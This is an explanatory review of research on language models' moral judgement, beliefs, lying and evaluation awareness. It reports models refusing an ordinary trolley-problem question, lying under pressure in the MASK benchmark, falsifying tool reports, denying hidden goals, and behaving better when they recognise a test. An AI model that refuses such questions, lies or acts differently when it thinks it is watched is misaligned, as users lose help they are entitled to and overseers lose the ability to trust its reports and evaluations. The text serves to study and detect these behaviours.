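A model that passed both halves might still be following a shallow rule, such as approving whenever the word "hurt" appears. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the case further, for instance by having an ambulance already at the scene. They also have to decide which facts are relevant, and moral theories disagree about this. Many people see a moral difference between killing one person to save five and letting one die to save five, but a strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, does not.

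### Competence and imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence matters in practice because it is better evidence than performance of how a model will behave in new situations.

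Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling moral competence from imitation the facsimile problem. A model trained on a lot of moral discussion can reproduce a good argument even if the considerations in it had no influence on the model's verdict. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, and people around the world apply different standards. They recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to expose failures, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. Their paper proposes such tests but does not settle whether any current model would pass them.

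The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more optimistic. It holds that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and suggests that readers test this by asking one about any moral problem. The answers are good evidence of performance, but a model that was only imitating moral reasoning would also answer fluently.

Researchers have begun to score more than a model's verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that most tests use ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, which leaves little for the model to recognise. They also want tests of whether a model notices that it needs more information. Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MoReBench*, scored models' written reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas against more than 23,000 criteria from experts, and found that models' results in maths,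 coding and science did not predict these scores. Both approaches measure receptivity better than scoring verdicts alone, but a model can write down a consideration that has no effect on its answer.

When another language model scores moral reasoning, the judge may not be competent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that should not matter. But a model that consistently picked out the wrong features would also pass this test.

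### How wording changes the verdict

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, and the models showed a stronger bias towards doing nothing (omission bias) than the people did.

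Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule. This omission bias could partly reflect a moral view, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, but respect for rules does not explain the whole preference.

In the second study, with 474 participants, most models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. This bias is harder to defend than the first, because someone who asks whether to stay in a job and then whether to leave it gets no usable advice from two answers of "no". People did not show this bias. A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

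Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version from before that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Chatbot training is therefore a likely source of the biases. It may have taught the model to answer cautiously in a way that affects its verdicts but not how it weighs the considerations, though comparing outputs cannot show whether this happened.

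In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) shows how much a refusal can distort a result. He repeated a study of two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. The original prompt named the dilemma and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Other prompts reversed the order of "yes" and "no", described the scenario in full, or asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers from GPT-4o and from o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

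| Model and dilemma | Original | Reversed | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| o3-mini, trolley | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to the original trolley prompt 69% of the time. Himmelreich thinks the request for advice triggered a safety response. That can't be the full explanation, because the version that described the dilemma also asked for advice and got 100% "yes". Naming the dilemma without describing it must also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the 14% "yes" rate on the original prompt is a poor measure of GPT-4o's view of the trolley problem, because most of the other answers were not judgements against pulling the lever.

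GPT-4o answered "yes" to the described version of the trolley case 100% of the time and to that of the footbridge case 0% of the time. Many people think that using a man's body to stop a trolley is a morally important difference, so the model seems to pass the half of the test about relevant differences and fail the half about irrelevant ones. However, these cases are among the most discussed in philosophy, so GPT-4o could have learned the usual answer to each from its training text.

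Even the same prompt gave different results on different days. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the model version had not changed. Himmelreich suspects that safety filters outside the model had changed. If he is right, the mechanism that produced the answers changed while the weights stayed the same.

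### Separating the judgement from the format

When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the proposal, or it may favour the word "no" or the option in that position. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, using 20 established dilemmas. One basic comparison asks a model whether it approves of an act and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that it answers "yes" to the first question and p₋ the probability that it answers "no" to the second. Both answers favour the act, so

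stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

If a model outputs "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an act, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes the act, its stance is 0.2, slightly in favour of the act. Its bias is −0.6, strongly towards "no". Reversing the order of the options shows how much of this bias comes from the position of "no" and how much from the word itself.

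Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had the largest bias, −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the position of the options for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary consistency check. But when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it. Pairing "approve" with "oppose" could not reveal this preference, because both questions offer an affirmative verdict.

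The models' underlying positions were much steadier. Haonan Huang also had them rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 forms that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. On an axis from −1 to 1, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across these forms. The decisions that the models stated in free text agreed closely with their ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

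Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements were untenable. This is true of claims based on a single format, but Haonan Huang's results suggest that researchers can still measure a stable judgement by combining several formats.

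### Reasons before and after deciding

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether models give the same kinds of reasons before a decision as after it. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and varied the groups' size, age, sex, fitness and social status. Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (about outcomes) and eight deontological (about duties and rights). Their balance score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones.

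When models decided first and explained afterwards, the average balance was 0.23, so outcomes dominated. When they reasoned first, it fell to 0.05. Reasoning first also went with saving the larger group more often. On a scale where 1 means always saving that group, models scored 0.79, compared with 0.64 when they decided first.

Models therefore saved more people when their stated reasons were less about outcomes. These findings are compatible because the deontological reasons included the equal value of every life, and models whose reasons mentioned it more often also tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues suggest that models asked to decide at once rely on learned associations with age or status and justify the decision afterwards. The change in reasons does not prove this, because the decisions also changed.

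Reasons that models gave before deciding were also more closely related to their decisions. But these correlations compare different models, so while they show that models that reason in certain ways tend to make certain choices, we can't tell from them whether a stated reason produced any particular decision.

### Reading ethical frameworks from activations

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Fan Huang, Kwak and An looked for moral reasoning in models' activations. They had models reason about everyday moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism, Kant's duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. The highest-scoring framework changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time.

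They trained linear probes on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict the division of points from the activations at the end of each step. The best probe for Llama had an error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of 0.123, compared with 0.159 for a baseline that used only the step number. For Qwen the figures were 0.137 and 0.165.

The probes therefore detected some information about frameworks, but the improvement was modest. The researchers read the model's activations after it had written the step, and the labels came from that same text. A probe could succeed by detecting words such as "duty" or "benefit", even if the framework played no part in the verdict.

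Fan Huang and colleagues also steered the models by adding a direction to their activations. They computed the direction from the difference between runs that kept to one framework and runs that switched, so the experiment tested consistency, not whether a duty-based model could become utilitarian. Before steering, Qwen was 2.8 percentage points more accurate in the consistent runs than in the others, and steering widened this gap to 4.0 points. In Llama, steering reversed the gap, from 1.3 points in favour of the consistent runs to 0.2 points against them.

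Changes in accuracy suggest that some verdicts changed, but the main results do not include the number of verdicts that steering reversed. The steered models were also compressed, while the unsteered ones were not, so compression could have caused the differences. A second experiment reduced the estimated switching between frameworks by up to 8.9%, but it only altered saved activations and produced no new text or verdicts. The study therefore does not establish whether steering changed the models' judgements or only their written reasoning.

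In a separate behavioural test, the researchers tried to argue the two models out of 40 of their judgements. When the researchers appealed to authority, the models said they had changed their position in 95% of attempts on consistent runs and in every attempt on the others. This is evidence against receptivity to reasons, because a model that recognises reasons should distinguish a good argument from an assertion of authority.

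The internal evidence is much more limited than the behavioural evidence. Behavioural studies cover many models, including recent commercial ones, and Haonan Huang's study alone included more than a million trials. The probing and steering experiments cover two open models and leave the most important question unanswered.

Causal mediation, which researchers have used to study bias, could test more directly whether the mechanism is the same. In the example of the stranger by the road, researchers would look for components that carry the effect of the injury when "yes" comes first. They would then copy those components' activations from the injury version into the version with the lift, with "no" first. If the answer moved towards "yes" by about as much as a real injury would move it, that would be good evidence that the same mechanism responds to the injury under both wordings.

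### Does sensitivity to format rule out responding to reasons?

A judge whose verdict depends on the order of "yes" and "no" is arguably not responding to reasons at all. The usual reply is that human judgements also shift with framing. *A moral Turing test* cites research in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone when they had to push the person themselves, and found the same pattern in two older GPT-3.5 models. This supports the reply only weakly, because pushing someone may matter morally.

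Cheung and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same rewordings. The wording affected people's answers somewhat and the models' answers far more, and only the models had a general bias towards "no". The human results show that some sensitivity to framing is compatible with responding to reasons, but they do not excuse a model that reverses its advice whenever the question is turned around.

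Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports a better reply, because it does not require an agent to respond perfectly to every reason. Model A's answers depended heavily on the order of the options, but the injury had the same effect in both orders. A bias in how a model gives its answer can hide a capacity to respond to reasons. The steady ratings that Haonan Huang reported suggest that something like this happens in real models.

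However, steady ratings are evidence for only half of the test. The dilemmas came from published research, nearly all word for word, and a model that had memorised a position on each would also give steady ratings. To rule this out, researchers would need to change the important facts in new dilemmas and check that the ratings change too.

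## Do language models have beliefs they can lie about?

Consistent answers don't show whether a model believes what it says, about either matters of fact or moral dilemmas. If a company's chatbot tells a customer that a faulty product is safe, it may be lying, but it may also be mistaken or playing a part. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical definitions, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, and lying means asserting something that one does not believe. A footballer's feint deceives without asserting anything, and a novelist writes false sentences without lying. On these definitions, a system without beliefs could produce false sentences but could not lie.

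### Two theories of belief

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein compare two traditions. According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, even if nothing inside it resembles a belief. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and picks up an umbrella believes that it will rain.

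Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right causal role in the system. On this view, two systems could behave alike even if only one had the belief.

The theories therefore require different evidence. An interpretationist decides whether a system has beliefs by testing how well a set of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour, and looks inside the system only if that helps with the prediction. A representationalist treats behaviour as indirect evidence and has to find the internal state that causes it.

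Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar disagreement in the 1970s about how to work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts. With an AI model, researchers can start from the computation, including the weights and activations. Chalmers wants them to identify the model's attitudes to whole propositions, not just the concepts it represents. A model with active features for "kill" and "humans" could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to identify the attitude, since the model might believe the proposition, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument.

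Chalmers also suggests that researchers can look for belief-like states without deciding whether those states are mental. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, although few people would say it has beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world but that it is unclear whether they have beliefs and desires. They see instability as the most serious threat to the claim that models have them, since a small change to a prompt can change a model's behaviour. One possible answer is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varying answers, in which case the variation is a sign of lying rather than a lack of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily,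 because we have "perfect internal access" to language models. However, that access is to numbers, and researchers still have to work out what the numbers represent.

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned the interpretationist idea into a measurement. If a model has a degree of belief about an unknown fact, that single number should predict its answers to many different questions about the fact.

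They tested nine models in three domains. In the first, the unknown fact was whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was whether a player in a game of Werewolf, where players hide their roles, was a werewolf. In the third, it was which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 outputs on each of the 500 cases in each domain. Three reported how likely the fact was, as a number, a range or a point on a five-point scale. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 came from presenting four decision thresholds in three ways: as a minimum probability, as the relative severity of two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. A bet that wins r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when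 the probability of illness is above 1/(r + 1), so a bet that wins two points is equivalent to a threshold of one third.

If z is the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, Smolin and Wilder assume that for each decision

logit Pr(action) = a + b·logit(z)

Here logit(z) is ln[z/(1 − z)], which is zero when z is 0.5 and grows without limit as z approaches 1. The values of a and b depend on the question, and z depends on the case. If a is 2.2 and b is 2 for the screening question, the model recommends screening 10% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.25 and 90% of the time when z is 0.5. With a larger b, the shift from rarely to usually recommending screening would be sharper.

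Smolin and Wilder require b to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill can never make screening less likely. Without restrictions of this kind, any set of answers would pass the test, because a single number can encode any set of answers if the rules for decoding it are complicated enough.

They estimated a and b from one group of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the model's three probability reports and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for strong models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve them. For the strongest models, predictions also remained accurate for a domain or a way of presenting the decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used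 to fit the formula.

The fit was much worse for weak models. Their decisions depended only loosely on z, and they answered equivalent questions differently. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

A weak model's failure at a task does not show that it has no beliefs, because the failure can have other causes. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models have had trouble with because they receive the word in chunks and not as letters. A weak model might likewise have a reasonable estimate of the patient's risk but be bad at converting it into a bet. Smolin and Wilder similarly suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them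 as probabilities.

The strong models' results also have more than one explanation. The prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so a strong model could write an estimate each time and apply the stated rule to it. Its answers would agree because the same patient data led to roughly the same estimate, even if the model had no view of the patient until it started writing. An interpretationist can accept this, since the belief still predicts the behaviour. But it affects what we attribute the belief to. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from judgements active at a given moment, which would appear in its activations.

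Smolin and Wilder's next experiment suggests that some of these beliefs form during the conversation. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case.

Asking the best models for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of the full method. But the models had no obvious reason to misreport their estimates, so these experiments don't show what happens when models have a reason to lie.

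### Telling a lie from a mistake

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested this with 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that can be checked, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Separately, the model answers a neutral question about the fact three times and, for yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions. If these answers conflict, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief about the fact, and they don't count anything it says about the fact as a lie.

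A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program then compares the claims. The official poverty rate was 11.4%. With the other figures invented, these are the possible results:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Honest and correct |
| 11.4% | 5% | Lie |
| 14% | 14% | Honest mistake |
| 14% | 11.4% | Lie, although the statement is true |

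Tests that only compare a model's statements with the facts cannot make these distinctions, so a model can seem more honest just by knowing more. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among the ten models whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 27%, and Grok 2 the highest, at 63%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

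To check the method, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o after each response whether it had been truthful, in wording meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. This supports the method less than it seems to, because GPT-4o could have reported a lie just because its earlier statement differed from the answer it would now give, even if nothing in its earlier processing had marked the statement as false.

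Ren and colleagues also assumed an intention to mislead when they designed MASK's scenarios and did not test for it separately, so a model that speaks for a company when told to may be closer to an actor than a liar. The pressure may also have changed the model's belief. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offered new evidence, but Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows that a model's estimate can shift with its own reasoning. To find out whether a model still held its original belief while it said something else, researchers would have to examine its activations at that moment.

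### Looking for truth in the activations

They would also need to know which internal states count as beliefs. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise:

- **Accuracy:** the states are generally true on subjects where we would expect the system to be right.
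- **Coherence:** they fit together, so that a system does not represent both a claim and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** they work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** they guide what the system does.

The more fully a state meets these conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that these probes, trained on affirmative statements, did not generalise to negated ones. A probe might correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true but fail on "Paris is not in France".

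Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two directions in models' activations that are related to truth. A general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. A polarity-sensitive direction also separates them, but the other way round when the statement is negated. These simplified positions show the pattern:

| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
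|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The general and polarity-sensitive directions always agree on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those may use either direction or both. A probe that adds the two together classifies every affirmative statement correctly but can't separate true negated statements from false ones. One that uses only the polarity-sensitive direction misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem, because only the general direction then fits all the labels.

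Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built better sets of statements and found that, in large enough models, a direction for truth carried over from one set to another. They could make a model treat true statements as false, and false ones as true, by intervening on that direction. This is good evidence of accuracy and uniformity, and some evidence of use. But a belief should guide more than judgements about which statements are true, and Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein still find the evidence on use unclear.

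An experiment that Chalmers describes shows how a state can meet one condition and not another. Researchers altered a middle layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The altered state guided some behaviour but did not fit with the rest of what the model represented about Rome.

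Researchers train truth probes on statements that they themselves consider true or false, but Friedman and Duede point out that "widely believed by experts" or "common knowledge" would fit nearly the same labels. The choice of concept made a large difference in Othello, where probes for "mine" and "yours" succeeded after linear probes for black and white had failed. To separate truth from popular opinion, researchers could use statements on which the two differ, such as common misconceptions that the model gets right.

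### Probes for lies

Training a probe to detect lies requires examples of lies, so researchers must first establish what the model believes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues investigated linear probes for deception in 2025. Researchers trained early probes of this sort on a narrow range of deceptive statements, and it was unclear whether one probe could recognise every kind.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 linear probes. The design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of training data or layer. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest response. Choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, and choosing the best probe for each type of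 deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure overstates the gain because those probes were chosen after the results were known. Still, the prompt should not matter so much if all the probes were detecting a single internal state of lying, so they do badly on uniformity.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used a much larger and more varied set of examples. They looked for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They count a model as believing something if any of three conditions holds: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model says it once a pressure to deny it is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. MASK relies on the second condition.

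The training set of 163,016 transcripts relies mainly on the first condition, because anyone can then tell from the transcript that a statement is false. In one type of example, an assistant misreports the output it has just received from a software tool. The best probe was a small transformer that read activations from six layers and many tokens at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the end of a transcript and compared the probe's scores for the model's replies "yes" and "no".

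The probe achieved an AUROC of 98.7% at detecting agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. The best monitor that read only the agents' actions achieved 97.7%, so most of the evidence in these cases was in the text.

Another experiment removed that evidence. Two models denied having a hidden goal. Researchers had trained one to have the goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was honest. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a reader would have had no basis for telling them apart. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. An earlier 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting.

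Internal evidence therefore distinguished cases that looked the same in the text. It is less certain that the probe detected a conflict between statement and belief. Training a model to have a goal may make the goal more familiar to it, and the probe might respond to that familiarity. This seems unlikely, since the probe was trained mainly on ordinary falsehoods, not hidden goals. A good control would be a model trained to discuss the goal at length without having it.

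A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a probe will be useful in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979 on agents using software tools. With a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With a limit of 1%, it caught only 18.9%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so longer runs are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If an overseer flagged every run with at least one alarm, and false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% rate would flag about a third of honest runs with 20 turns.

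This result provides little evidence about belief for a more basic reason. Google's Gemini produced the runs, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore could not have detected what Gemini believed. It detected signs of falsification in the text, which is useful to an auditor, but it would work equally well if Gemini had no beliefs.

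### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede argue that even if a probe found a state in the lying model itself that met all four conditions, the state might not be a belief. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. An electrician may treat every wire as live, even one that is almost certainly dead.

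Acceptances guide action, can concern any subject and have to fit together to some extent, so they can look a lot like beliefs. The difference appears only when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances depend on what is at stake. The lawyer, for example, may admit at home to doubts about the client. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, because they show only whether activations correlate with a label such as "true". The distinction matters for lying because a model told to speak for a company might accept the company's position for the length of the conversation.

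Friedman and Duede compare research on language models with neuroscience, following a 2017 article by Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish find objects in the dark with a weak electric field, and when two of them meet, each changes its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They had to watch the fish hunt to realise that broad signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on language models should likewise start from behaviour in a wide range of realistic settings.

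As an example, Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede consider this finding useful regardless of whether models have beliefs. But it does not distinguish belief from acceptance, because a model that had merely adopted the position for the rest of the conversation could have shifted in the same way.

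The argument is strong against the claim that a probe trained in one setting reads beliefs, but weaker as a case for putting behaviour first. Researchers can also take internal readings in many contexts, with different stakes and evidence, to see whether the supposed belief stays the same. The fish example supports both kinds of work, because the scientists learned which signals to use by observing behaviour and found the filter inside the fish.

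### A learned way of talking

A representationalist can reply that behavioural evidence is limited too, because a model could give consistent answers without having any state that represents the facts. Models learn from text written by people who have beliefs, and those people's statements, estimates and decisions usually agree with each other, so a model could simply learn which answers go together. Smolin and Wilder's z would fit such a model just as well, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Block's lookup table is an extreme case of the same problem.

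How much this matters depends on how far the tests go beyond what the model has learned. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned a form of addition in two stages. It first memorised the training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. Much later in training, it developed a general method that also worked on new problems. It gave the same answers to the training examples at both stages but computed them in completely different ways. Testing it on new examples revealed the difference without anyone examining its internal workings.

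If a way of talking led to the right estimates, bets and decisions in every new situation, an interpretationist would say that it simply was belief. A representationalist would point to the two identical denials, one of which was a lie. An observer who saw only those transcripts would have to treat the two models alike. An interpretationist can look beyond the transcripts, however, and could reply that the lying model's behaviour in other circumstances would expose the lie. In practice, an overseer may be unable to create those circumstances and may have to decide from the conversation at hand.

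### Combining the two kinds of evidence

A joint test would follow one fact through several contexts while recording the model's answers and activations. To rule out memorised answers, researchers might give the model invented inspection reports indicating that a bridge is unsafe. They would use Smolin and Wilder's method to infer z from the model's probability reports and its decisions about whether lorries should cross. They would also measure the activations along a truth direction found using other facts.

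They would then change the circumstances one at a time. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | The stakes rise | New evidence shows the bridge is safe | An official asks for a reassuring statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes the bridge is unsafe | z and the internal reading stay the same, though decisions may become more cautious | Both change | The statement changes, but the internal reading does not |
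| The model accepts it for planning | Both may change | Both may stay the same while the plan requires it | The internal reading may change with the new purpose |
| The model has learned how people talk about unsafe bridges | Answers follow the wording of the prompt | Answers follow the wording of the prompt | The statement changes, with no stable internal reading for it to contradict |

Researchers could test whether the model uses the state by intervening on it. If they shifted the internal reading from "unsafe" to "safe", the model's probability reports, bets and decisions about lorries should all change by the amounts expected from a single change in z. A shift of the same size in an unrelated direction should not produce these changes. If only the sentence "the bridge is unsafe" changed, the state would be more closely related to wording than to belief. For the official's request, researchers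 would also need honest runs of the same length to measure how often the probe falsely detects a lie.

The two theories might still disagree if a single z predicted everything the model does in every context but no probe detected a matching state inside it. An interpretationist would say that the model believes the bridge is unsafe, and that it lied to the official if it meant to mislead. A representationalist would withhold judgement, because the probes might have targeted the wrong concept.

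## Do models behave differently when they detect a test?

Every experiment on a model's beliefs, biases or moral judgements relies on the assumption that the model acts in the experiment as it would elsewhere. A company that tests a coding agent for sabotage, for example, wants to know what the agent will do in real projects. On the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, the tester creates the relevant circumstances and observes what the model does. But a model that recognises the test may not be in those circumstances, so the test can mask a disposition that the model has in ordinary use.

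Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, whether or not it says so, evaluation awareness. How far it distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises the test and on how much difference that makes. If r is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

bad behaviour in the test = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

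Suppose a model recognises 60% of test runs as tests, and misbehaves in 2% of those and 12% of the rest. The test will show a misbehaviour rate of 6%, half the 12% to expect in ordinary use. If the model misbehaved in 12% of runs whether or not it recognised the test, the result would be accurate however often it did so.

To compare how often a model behaves well when it recognises a test and when it doesn't, researchers have to change whether it recognises the test while keeping everything else the same. Sorting test runs by whether the model noticed would not give reliable rates, because the scenarios that look artificial may also be the ones where it is easiest to behave well.

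### Asking models to spot tests

The most direct way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents using tools. AUROC here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one.

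Li and colleagues ran a similar study with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each commercial developer scored higher than that developer's older models.

The scores also depended on choices unrelated to the model's ability. Needham's team had picked its questions because they worked well for GPT-4.1, and choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. The source of the real transcripts also mattered. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings. Some of the apparent ability to recognise tests may therefore come from recognising another model's style.

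It is unclear whether being a test is a single property that a model could recognise. On two benchmarks made of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 hardly ever classified a transcript as a test when asked about the motive behind it, but classified more than 89% as tests when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of useful work.

All these results concern how well models can identify tests when asked. Being asked may itself make a model suspicious, and nobody has checked that models answer honestly. AUROC corrects for this suspicion only if the question raises the ratings of test and real transcripts about equally. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

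### Counting unprompted remarks

Researchers can also count how often a model mentions testing in its reasoning without a prompt to do so. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in some of its tests. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. (A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release.)

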